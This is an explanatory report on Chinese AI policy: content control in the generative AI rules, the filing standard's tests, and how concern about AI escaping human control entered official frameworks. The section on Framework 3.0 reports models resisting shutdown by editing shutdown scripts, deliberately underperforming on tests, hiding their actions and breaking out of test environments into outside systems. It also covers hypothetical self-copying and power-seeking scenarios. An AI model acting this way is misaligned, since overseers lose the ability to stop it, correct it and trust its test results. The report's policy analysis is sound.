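# Political control and the fear of uncontrolled AI in China

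## What do political security and loss of control mean in Chinese AI policy?

China has some of the world's earliest binding rules on artificial intelligence. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, writes that information control is a central goal of three of them, which cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request). China's leaders also say that AI must stay under human control. Xi Jinping, general secretary of the ruling Chinese Communist Party, included that demand in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles from October 2023. The initiative turned a phrase that a ministry's advisers had used two years earlier into a principle of the top leadership, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*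 (Sheehan, 2024).

The Chinese government wants to control both what AI says and what it does, and it is not obvious how these two aims are related. A party that worries about its hold on power might also worry about AI that nobody can stop. Policing chatbots might instead leave officials too little attention for that danger. Or officials may not separate the two problems. Choosing among these answers requires careful use of the key terms, because several have more than one meaning in Chinese and in English.

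### Loss of control, misuse and forbidden output

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer correct or stop what it does. Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) maintain its servers. The agent copies itself to machines outside the company and keeps working after the engineers have revoked its access. In a 2021 paper, Wen Gao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, and his co-authors considered a scenario at the extreme end, in which an AI improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. They expected catastrophe unless people prepare sufficient countermeasures.

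Misuse differs from loss of control because the system does what its user wants. When a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to get money from her parents, the problem is the fraudster, and the remedies are the usual ones for crime.

Content control here means the rules and techniques that govern what an AI system may say or show, above all on political subjects. For example, a chatbot might give a user in Shanghai an admiring account of Taiwan's democratisation. In July 2025, China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, described a set of sample test questions for Chinese AI models that places this subject under "undermining national unity". The company that runs the chatbot would have a problem with the regulator, but it could still retrain the model, filter the answer or switch the service off, so nobody would have lost control in the sense above.

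These categories can overlap. If a criminal releases an agent and then cannot recall it, misuse has become loss of control. A chatbot that keeps giving forbidden answers after repeated retraining has, in a small way, resisted correction. An official who works on such chatbots could therefore sincerely believe that he is already working on the control of AI. Whether he is depends on whether his methods still work on systems that can act as well as talk.

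### Regime security and political security

Regime security means that a country's rulers and the political system they lead stay in power. The concept applies to any country, and it is narrower than national security because a nation may outlive many governments.

Political security is an official Chinese term and part of the "holistic approach to national security", a doctrine that Xi presented on 15 April 2014 at the first full meeting of the Party's Central Commission for National Security. The government restated the doctrine in a bilingual white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era* (Foreign Languages Press, May 2025). According to the white paper, the core of political security is the security of the political system and of *zhengquan*, which is officially translated as "state power" but could equally be translated as "regime". In China's case, the government says this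 means the Party's governing status and the socialist system, and in a later passage it also includes ideology.

In practice, then, "political security" and "regime security" mean much the same thing, but "regime security" doesn't imply that the rulers' survival is either good or bad for the country. The white paper presents their survival as good for the country. It describes the Party, the people and the country as "an inseparable whole" and predicts that China would fragment without political security.

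The doctrine ranks its parts. The people's safety is the aim, political security the root and economic security the base; military, technological, cultural and public security protect the whole, and international security supports it. Translations of the word for "root" differ. The white paper has "grounded in political security", China Daily (2025) has "the fundamental task", and the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* has the literal "as its root". None of these makes political security minor, and the government calls it the "lifeline" of national security. The claim that the Party and the people are inseparable reconciles having the people's safety as the aim with putting political security first.

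For AI policy, the ranking matters less than the instruction that accompanies it. Officials are to approach security in every other field from the standpoint of political security, stop risks in one field from spreading to another, and keep non-political risks from becoming political. The Foreign Languages Press text lists AI among twenty fields. An official who took this literally would ask what a runaway AI system could do to the Party's rule.

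That is an inference from a general text, though. On protecting AI, the white paper reports "a regulatory and assessment system for AI safety and security" and better protective measures, but it does not name a particular danger. The doctrine gives a reason why concern for the regime might extend to uncontrolled AI, but it is not an example of that happening.

### *Anquan* and *kekong*

English-speaking engineers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents and a system's own faults, from security, which concerns attackers. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan*, so the white paper's official translators repeatedly had to choose between them. In one sentence of the preface, they translated *anquan* first as the "safety" of the people and then as political "security". In one sub-heading, the Chinese uses the word once for networks, data and AI together, and the translators wrote "cybersecurity,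 data security, and AI safety and security".

In AI policy, *anquan* can refer to preventing catastrophic accidents, protecting a model against hackers, or "content security", meaning the absence of politically sensitive material. Some analysts translate it as "safety/security" when the context does not make the meaning clear.

The context often settles what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that produces a plan for economic and social policy about once every five years, called for oversight of AI *anquan*. Sheehan noted that the phrase appeared in a subsection on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while the plenum's brief remarks on AI-generated content were in another section. He concluded that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public rather than chatbots' answers, but he could not tell which threats it had in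 mind.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, saw in it a surprising degree of agreement with Western developers about safeguards. Alex Colville of China Media Project objected that ten of the seventeen had contributed to an official standard whose list of risks begins with violations of the core socialist values, the Party's official values, which generative AI services must uphold. He thinks the pledge probably puts political security first too. The overlap shows that these ten companies know and work with the political sense of the word. It is weaker evidence of what they meant by it in the pledge, because a firm can work on two documents about different problems. Sheehan's method of reading the neighbouring clauses seems safer, but it has to be repeated for each document.

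*Kekong* means "controllable". Controllable by whom, and in what respect, depends on the setting.

In industrial policy, *kekong* ("controllable") usually appears in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, literally "autonomous and controllable", which describes chips, software and supply chains that do not depend on foreign suppliers. The Foreign Languages Press translation renders the phrase as "self-reliant", omitting the reference to control. For years senior leaders asked for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judges from the context that they mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology.

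Applied to a chatbot, *kekong* can mean that the output stays within the rules. A related, harmless technical idea is "controllable generation", the research field that studies how to steer the topic, tone or format of what a model writes.

"Controllable" can also mean that people can interrupt the system, correct it and switch it off, which is the sense closest to loss of control. After the 2024 plenum, the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, carried an opinion piece that called for "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability" of general-purpose large models. Sheehan took the piece to refer to risks like those in Western debates about advanced AI.

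A system can be controllable in one sense and not in another. A model that a Chinese firm trains on Chinese chips, and that never discusses a banned subject, may still run an automated task that its operators cannot stop. An American model that can be reliably shut off is still uncontrollable to Beijing in the industrial sense, because its supplier is foreign. The wording of Xi's 2023 initiative therefore matters, since "human control" is harder to read as a demand for Chinese suppliers than "controllable" alone.

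### The offices involved

Five bodies recur in what follows.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It also runs the filing procedure, by which a company has a generative AI service assessed and registered before public release.
- TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards. It also publishes the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework), which it first issued in September 2024.
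- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. Guarding the regime is part of its job.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) oversees the technology industries. In the 2023 reorganisation, which the Zhengzhou Evening News (2023) printed, it took over planning for high-tech industry from the science ministry.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (the science ministry) kept basic research, the national laboratories and research integrity. An expert committee attached to it wrote the 2021 ethical norms in which the phrase about human control appeared.

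The official record suggests that the CAC sits under the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, although China Media Project places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. The CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) turned the Party's leading group for cyberspace into the Commission and gave it its own office. The plan also put the Propaganda Department in charge of the press, publishing and film, but those provisions do not mention the internet regulator. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) likewise lists the CAC as the "same as" the Commission's office, meaning one body with a state name and a Party name. By contrast, it lists the State Council Information Office as a body whose functions the Propaganda Department performs.

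Lingua Sinica's reference entry *Cyberspace Administration of China* lists Zhuang Rongwen as both head of the CAC and a deputy head of the Propaganda Department, which likely explains the confusion. But the CAC answers to a separate Party body, the Commission, which Xi chairs according to the same entry.

The CAC is not a branch of the Propaganda Department, so its formal position does not require it to treat AI as a propaganda matter. Its experience may still lead it to do so, since Sheehan describes online content control as its core competency. Sheehan also suggested in 2023 that the CAC's lead over other agencies might weaken as regulation moved on to other problems.

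### Three hypotheses

*Carry-over* is the hypothesis that concern for regime security makes a government more worried about loss of control, because rulers who tolerate no rival centre of power should not tolerate an artificial one. It predicts that the officials who guard the regime, in the security services and the Party leadership, will name AI escape as a threat to it. Warnings from computer scientists would not be enough to support the hypothesis, since scientists in many countries give them without any thought of protecting a ruling party. Sheehan traces the early momentum on the issue in China to elite scientists, whose advice carries weight with the government. Evidence for carry-over would have to include an official argument that links the Party's survival to the control of AI.

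*Crowding out* is the hypothesis that content control takes attention, staff and money that would otherwise go to work on loss of control. If so, that work should suffer where content control grows. Evidence would include laboratories moving safety staff to censorship, or regulators testing thousands of answers but never testing whether an agent accepts being shut down. A small amount of work on loss of control proves little by itself, because it could have other causes. Chinese leaders also fear falling behind the United States, and policy advisers often repeat the Party's phrase that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A company in a hurry might neglect loss of control even without content duties. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires comparing places or periods with heavier and lighter content duties.

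*Conflation* is the hypothesis that Chinese AI policy uses the same words, tests and offices for political security and loss of control, and does not distinguish between them. The ambiguity of *anquan* is obvious but rather weak evidence for this, because speakers of any language use context to interpret ambiguous words. Shared offices are also weak evidence, because one office can run two programmes without confusing them. Stronger evidence would be officials accepting a test of a system's political answers as proof that it will obey a command to stop. A document that puts the two concerns in separate places and prescribes different measures for them would count against conflation. On Sheehan's reading, the 2024 plenum decision at least kept them in separate places.

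The holistic doctrine cannot be used to decide among the three, because parts of it would encourage each. Viewing every field from the standpoint of political security would encourage carry-over, ranking the fields would encourage crowding out, and grouping twenty fields under one word would encourage conflation.

Each hypothesis can also be partly true. The Ministry of State Security might worry about escaped AI for the regime's sake, while an overworked safety team at a chatbot company only filters answers and a standards committee puts both problems on one checklist. Conflation could also cause crowding out, if a company passes its political tests and believes that it has dealt with *anquan*. But full conflation and full carry-over cannot both be true of the same official at the same time, because an official who fears AI escape as a danger to the Party must have noticed that it differs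 from a chatbot's bad answer.

Different kinds of evidence about Chinese leaders' concerns should be weighed separately. A speech or declaration shows what leaders want an audience to hear. When China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at the British summit of 2023, it took on no new requirements and kept its seat in international talks, and Sheehan could not say whether the signature expressed real concern or diplomatic manoeuvre. A binding rule is better evidence of priorities, because companies must spend money to obey it, but it also reflects what the office that wrote it knows how to enforce. Private beliefs are the hardest to establish, because how often leaders talk about uncontrolled AI may not reflect how much they fear it. Outsiders are unsure even of basic facts about the main regulator, the CAC. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator*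 (2022) promised readers both what "we think we know" about it and what "we don't".

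## What do China's generative AI rules control?

China's main binding rule on chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures), which has only 24 articles. The CAC released a draft in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other regulators on 10 July, the Library of Congress reported in *China* (2023). It took effect on 15 August 2023.

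Most of the substance is in Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The article's first paragraph requires companies to uphold the core socialist values. It bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or promotes separatism. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. Four more paragraphs cover discrimination, commercial wrongs, personal rights, and the transparency and accuracy of the service.

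The Interim Measures apply only to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. A company that builds a model and uses it only in-house is exempt.

### From news feeds to chatbots

The political clause predates chatbots. Sheehan traces the first of these rules to 2017, when the Party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, the company later known for TikTok. Algorithms decided what each reader of those apps saw, and the Party thought this threatened its ability to set the agenda of public discussion. The resulting rule on recommendation algorithms, which the CAC and three other bodies released in December 2021, required platforms to promote "mainstream value orientations" and to adjust their lists of trending topics by hand to reflect government priorities.

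By then the rule had expanded to cover other concerns. Journalists and academics had documented how delivery apps pushed riders into dangerous schedules, so the drafters added protections for workers. They also restricted price discrimination and gave users the right to turn off recommendations.

The same rule created the algorithm registry, a government database that later rules have reused. Developers must register an algorithm if it has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. The requirement doesn't depend on how capable the model is or what it could do with access to a computer.

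The next rule covered "deep synthesis", a term the technology company Tencent popularised as a politically safer name for deepfakes and other synthetic media. It required labels on synthetic content that might mislead people, real-name registration for users, and adherence to "the correct political direction". Regulators finalised it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

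The CAC's draft on generative AI followed within five months. Sheehan says it covered almost the same ground, with more about text and training data. The draft would have required companies to ensure that their data and their chatbots' answers were "true and accurate", which he thought might be impossible. The final version requires companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but it still lists the core socialist values first.

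### One chatbot on its way through filing

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing in the algorithm registry for any service that could influence or mobilise public opinion. The article doesn't define these services, but they presumably include general-purpose chatbots open to the public. It also doesn't set a standard for passing the assessment.

The company will find the numbers in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in force since 1 November 2025. The standard was developed from a document that TC260 published in February 2024, according to the translators' notes in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the English version from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

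These numbers have less legal force than their precision suggests. The catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists the standard as "Recommended", and the two appendices with the list of risks and most of the test procedures are marked "for reference". But the drafters wrote the standard to support filing, and China Media Project reports that a model has to meet the CAC's standards to pass. A company could in theory prove its chatbot acceptable some other way, but few would want to try.

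**Training data.** Before collecting text from a website or dataset, the company must check a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company must not collect from that source. It must check the data again after collection, then filter everything it has kept using keywords, automatic classifiers and human reviewers. Foreign data, which here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, is allowed in "reasonable" combination with domestic data, but the standard does not specify the proportion.

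The company also employs people to label examples of safe and unsafe answers. They have to pass an assessment first, and a second person reviews every safety label. The company can then use these examples to retrain the model.

The company must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. At least 200 must relate to each of the eight risks that the standard groups under core socialist values, and at least 100 to each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company chooses the other 7,500 itself.

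**Test questions.** The next step is a bank of at least 2,000 questions intended to provoke bad answers, updated every month. One of the standard's main drafting bodies helped write the sample set that includes the question on Taiwan's democratisation, and that set suggests what the political questions test for. According to China Media Project, the set also treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism or extremism.

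For this test, the standard counts only the model's unprocessed output, so a company can't pass by adding a filter to a model that would otherwise answer freely. It has to change the model itself, and those changes may remain when someone else runs it. China Media Project used a third-party provider to ask DeepSeek's R1, in English, about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The model named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 did recommend some programmes, along with official ones, so models produced under the same system still differ.

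**Refusals.** Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the chatbot declines to answer. One contains questions it must refuse, and the other contains questions it must *not* refuse. The second bank has to cover thirteen topics, nine of them about China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history, and heroes and martyrs. A chatbot that refused every political question would therefore fail, because it has to discuss the political system acceptably.

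| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each medium | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data for each medium | 98% free of listed risks |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
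| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A 90 per cent pass mark is fairly lenient, and it covers all the risks combined. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on subversion, the minimum, and a chatbot gets all 50 wrong. It loses about 2.5 percentage points and can still pass. It is hard to believe that the CAC would accept such a chatbot, so the published thresholds are probably a poor guide to how much political error the regulator tolerates.

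According to Sheehan, the company then submits information to the registry on how it trained and deployed the algorithm, including the datasets, along with its own report assessing the algorithm's security. The government publishes a shortened version of each successful filing. Under the Interim Measures, inspectors can also ask the company to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms.

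After releasing a chatbot, the company has the same responsibility for what it writes as a producer of online content. If the company discovers an illegal answer, it must stop the output, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with the chatbot, keep records and report them. The standard also calls for staff to monitor the service, suspension of users who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and a new internal assessment after each important update.

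The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. They refer to penalties in other laws and, where those laws set no penalty, allow regulators to issue warnings, criticize the provider publicly, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Suspension probably matters most to a company whose product is a chatbot.

### The 31 risks

The standard turns Article 4 of the 2023 rule into a checklist. It sorts its 31 risks into five classes, one for each of the article's five paragraphs.

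| Class | Risks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and social instability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other |
| Commercial wrongs | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other |
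| Personal rights | 7 | Physical and mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other |
| Reliability | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, in services with higher safety needs |

Only the first three risks in the first class are explicitly political. Content moderators everywhere deal with violence and pornography. The remaining four risks can be interpreted broadly. Most governments would object to the promotion of terrorism, for example, but the sample questions show how far an official could stretch the word. On this reading, between three and seven of the 31 risks concern political content, which is less than a quarter even at the higher count.

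Counting risks understates how much work politics makes for the company. The standard requires twice as many keywords for each risk in the first class as for each kind of discrimination, and none for the commercial and personal risks. It also requires at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first class and each kind of discrimination, but only 20 for every other risk. If the company sticks to these minimums, the first class accounts for 400 of the 1,130 questions assigned to particular risks, or 35 per cent. The company can use the remaining 870 questions for any risks it likes, and one that fears the regulator will probably use many of them for politics.

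Still, a compliance officer at the Hangzhou company would spend a good part of her week on copyright licences and consent for personal data, which the standard also covers in detail. China's AI rules grew out of concern about political content and put it first, but they also regulate other matters.

### Labels and artificial companions

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how regulators have since used the same tools for purposes further from censorship, such as "end-to-end" labelling of AI-generated content. The Interim Measures had already extended the deep synthesis labels to generated images and video. Separate labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require both visible or audible labels and hidden marks in a file's metadata, and require platforms to check for them. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026)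 lists labelling among the causes of stricter enforcement in 2026.

Labels are difficult to class as political or protective. A label on a cloned voice may save a family from fraud, but together with real-name registration it also helps the authorities find out who started a political rumour. Sheehan's history suggests that officials wanted this from the start, since the Party identified deepfakes as a threat to its information environment.

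The two kinds of duty are easier to separate in the rules on companion services. The CAC and four other bodies published these rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual girlfriend or a chatbot that keeps an elderly person company. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

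AI companions are subject to familiar political duties. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, companions may not produce content that incites subversion or separatism or violates the core socialist values, and their training data must conform to those values too. The list of forbidden content is longer than in 2023, and now includes illegal religious activity and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

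Most of the text, though, protects users:

- Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors, and need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14.
- If a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user of the time.
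- Companies may not design a companion to replace real relationships, control a user's psychology or create addiction.
- When a user asks to leave, the companion has to stop at once and may not try to keep the conversation going.

A company must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover seven subjects, including training data, emergency responses and the protection of minors and the elderly, but none is explicitly about political content. Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$30,000), with the highest reserved for harm to life or health.

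Not everyone would accept this division of the duties. *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value embedding and procedural defence"), by the Fudan University researcher 辛 (2026), compares the draft companion rules with laws in New York and California. In 辛's account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and aims to build good values into the product. On this view, instilling values is a way of protecting people. This argument is more convincing for the ban on manipulating teenagers than for the ban on historical nihilism, which protects the Communist Party.

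### What the rules leave out

None of the 31 risks concerns a model that acts on its own. Thirty are kinds of content or harms that content can cause. The other is unfair competition by a company that misuses its algorithms.

The omission is clearest in the standard's treatment of critical infrastructure and "automatic control". The standard calls for protection appropriate to the danger when generative AI is used in these areas, but the two specific risks it lists for them are that the content is badly wrong or that it is no help. An assessor following the appendix would check whether the plans include suitable protective measures, but not whether the system could ignore an operator or keep working after its permissions had been withdrawn.

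Some technical clauses come closer to addressing uncontrolled AI. Companies have to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), watch for malicious inputs and prepare emergency measures. These steps are useful against hackers and might also help with a misbehaving model. No clause requires companies to prove that they can stop the service, though a clause on stability requires backups to keep it running.

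The binding rules do require the Hangzhou company to halt illegal output, and a companion service with a serious safety problem to restrict its functions or suspend itself. All of these duties depend on the company being able to stop its system. That is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot on a company's own servers, which may be why nobody thought to test it. It is less reasonable for software that can copy files and use other computers. The rules also exempt in-house use, so a laboratory could run such a system for months without these duties before offering anything to the public.

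One shouldn't read too much into this, because the drafters were regulating consumer services that produce content, and rules written for one kind of risk often leave out others. The standard's February 2024 forerunner had a passage on long-term risks, which the drafters later dropped. Sheehan reports "emerging safeguards" on agents. The companion rules also encourage companies to test their services in an official "sandbox", an isolated testing platform, according to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), but they don't specify any test of whether a system obeys.

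Two other measures from 2026 are more likely to contain rules on autonomous systems. The AI ethics review measures require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, and outside experts review some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. These measures apply to more than public chatbots, so they could in principle cover a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory. The industry ministry has also published a system of standards for humanoid robots. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a response to questions of physical safety and liability when AI operates in the physical world. A robot can injure someone without having escaped human control, but rules for robots at least have to address what the machine does.

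### New rules since October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of which concern AI, including large models and agents. Although the list was a draft, companies immediately had to start registering exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft would restrict exports of the core technology of models trained on data officially classed as "important", if the models have at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's top ten.

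A ministry spokesperson said that the export controls would help to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But the rule that took effect requires exporters to tell the government before they send the technology abroad. Registration may keep a model out of the hands of foreign criminals, which the ministry also gave as a reason, but it doesn't make the model easier to stop in China. Here "controllable" seems to have moved back towards its industrial sense, which concerns who owns and supplies the technology.

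Future legislation may address uncontrolled AI more directly. In 2023 Sheehan expected China to draft a comprehensive AI law within a few years. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, officials still described legislation as planned in November 2026 and were also preparing safety standards to cover AI from development to deployment. The summary links these standards to the fear that more capable systems could escape human control. The reports gave no timetable.

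## How did AI escaping human control enter China's official documents?

China's chatbot rules don't cover AI systems that their operators cannot stop. The idea of such systems entered official documents through ethical guidelines, diplomatic statements and a non-binding framework. Whether scientists or security officials raised it first matters for the carry-over hypothesis.

### From the science ministry to the Party leadership

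In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance issued six ethical norms. One included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan regards this as the first hint that specific worries about advanced AI had reached policy debates. But the norms were soft law from one ministry's advisers, so a company could ignore them without breaking any rule.

Before ChatGPT, the science ministry was the only part of the government to mention humans losing control of AI, Sheehan told Colville (2024) in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*.

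Diplomats took up the subject in 2023. On 18 July Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries had to prevent AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He also wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which is very close to what this report means by loss of control. Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American advocacy group. MIRI selected them to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the memo is a poor guide to how often Chinese officials talk this way.

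Three months later, China used Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative to ask other countries to accept a principle that had begun as advice to Chinese developers.

The Party's Third Plenum decision of July 2024 carried more weight at home, but its wording was vaguer. In the official English translation, it calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", without mentioning human control. The position of this passage in the text suggests that it concerns large-scale dangers, but the Party's own explanations were inconsistent. The *People's Daily* opinion piece was about advanced models, while Sheehan found that an official explainer instead listed employment, privacy and "norms of international relations". The decision is therefore rather weak evidence that the leadership was thinking of AI escaping human control.

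Sheehan also told Colville that the leadership's attitude to AI had changed more broadly. Until mid-2023, the top leaders could leave AI to the CAC because they saw it mainly as a matter of managing public opinion. After that, the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted a more direct role because they had come to see AI as a question of national power and geopolitical position. A leadership that wants influence over global AI rules has a reason to talk about human control whether or not it is worried about losing it.

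### One scenario, revised twice

On 9 September 2024, two months after the plenum, the standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*. It contained China's first explicit official scenario of future AI escaping control, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The framework stated that an AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks external power could not be ruled out, and that such an AI might then compete with humans for control.

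They did not explain how or when this might happen. The self-awareness step also seems unnecessary, because a program can copy itself or ignore a command without being conscious.

In version 2.0, a year later, the drafters kept these steps and added a cause, "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", as translated in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). If AI improves gradually, regulators may see trouble coming and tighten the rules, but after a sudden leap they would have to rely on whatever safeguards already existed.

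The safeguards in 2.0 were also more concrete. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe a new appendix on trustworthy AI with loss of control at the top. The appendix calls for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the drafters suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". They did not specify how to test whether these would work on a system that resists them.

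Version 2.0 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The CAC later published an expert commentary on its website that, according to NDTV, described the principle as a guard against risks to human survival and development and referred to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote a similar explainer that counted the attention to existential risks among the most important changes. An expert's commentary isn't policy, and Sheehan and Singer warn that these explainers are an imperfect guide to future rules. Still, the CAC was willing to publish a discussion of human survival on its own website.

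Xi returned to the subject on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. "With AI advancing at a staggering speed", he said, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI also quotes him calling for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". Xi went further than the 2023 initiative by naming the danger of losing control as well as the principle of human control.

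Two months later TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) listed the same four systems in the same order and ended the sentence with the same phrase about human control. Its preface also referred to the four "questions of the times" from Xi's speech. Xi had asked for attention to AI's "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, but the Framework's drafters had already been sorting risks this way, so the experts seem to have supplied some of Xi's vocabulary before quoting him as their authority.

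The preface to 3.0 makes the new claim that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models optimise themselves and recursively improve, with each generation of AI helping to build a better one. It raises the question of whether the speed and direction of this process might exceed what humans can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. The 2.0 scenario began with a leap that might occur in the future, whereas 3.0 describes the acceleration as already under way and treats only the loss of control as uncertain.

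The drafters also had incidents to report by then. In a box headed "unexpected autonomous behaviour", they cite industry reports of models that

- refused to stop after a shutdown command, and edited or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish the task;
- recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done;
- broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded into real outside systems to improve their scores.

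The drafters name no company, but the last item closely matches the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control a system, to interrupt it, and to trust its safety tests. None of this requires the system to be self-aware, and an engineer could investigate all of it.

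### Counting the risks in version 3.0

TC260 arranged the risks in the Framework quite differently from the 31 in its filing standard, which start with political content.

The Framework divides risks into three classes: those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people use it, and those that the technology causes for society. The count below covers the first 28 risks, which are all the inherent risks and the first part of the class on use. The lower figures include only risks clearly about the subject. The higher figures also include risks that touch on it, such as an attack that makes a model produce "illegal information", a category that includes political content.

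| Part of the list | Risks | Political content | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | 0–1 | 1–2 |
| Algorithms | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Data | 7 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Computing and supply chains | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents | 4 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Robots and other physical AI | 4 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Cybersecurity (first three) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **28** | **0–2 (0–7%)** | **2–5 (7–18%)** |

The two clear cases of loss of control are the fourth and 28th risks. The fourth is a model that breaks rules, seizes permissions or refuses instructions, and the 28th is an agent that decides by itself to launch a cyberattack. The broader count adds poorly aligned models, agents whose plans drift from what the user wanted, and groups of robots in which one machine's loss of control spreads to the rest.

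Political content appears further down the list. OhmyNews (2026), a South Korean news site, reports that 3.0 includes illegal information that threatens ideological security, as well as "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to manipulate what a population believes. Neither is among the first 28, so the political share of the complete list must be higher than in the table. The share for loss of control would also change, because 3.0 mentions AI's escape from human control again at the end, as an example of the third class.

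The drafters list risks within the model first and risks to society later, so a model that refuses instructions comes before propaganda. The order does not necessarily reflect the importance of the risks. Writing about version 2.0, which listed nearly thirty risks, Sheehan and Singer said they did not expect the priority of content control to change. But the committee does distinguish between a model disobeying instructions and a model giving a forbidden answer, because it listed them in different places.

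The list also goes beyond technical risks. The 17th risk, the last in the inherent class, is that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. 3.0 therefore treats American sanctions as an inherent safety risk of AI, just as it does a model that resists shutdown. Its use of *anquan* to cover both complicates citing it as proof that China shares Western worries about AI.

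### Scientists, regulators and diplomats

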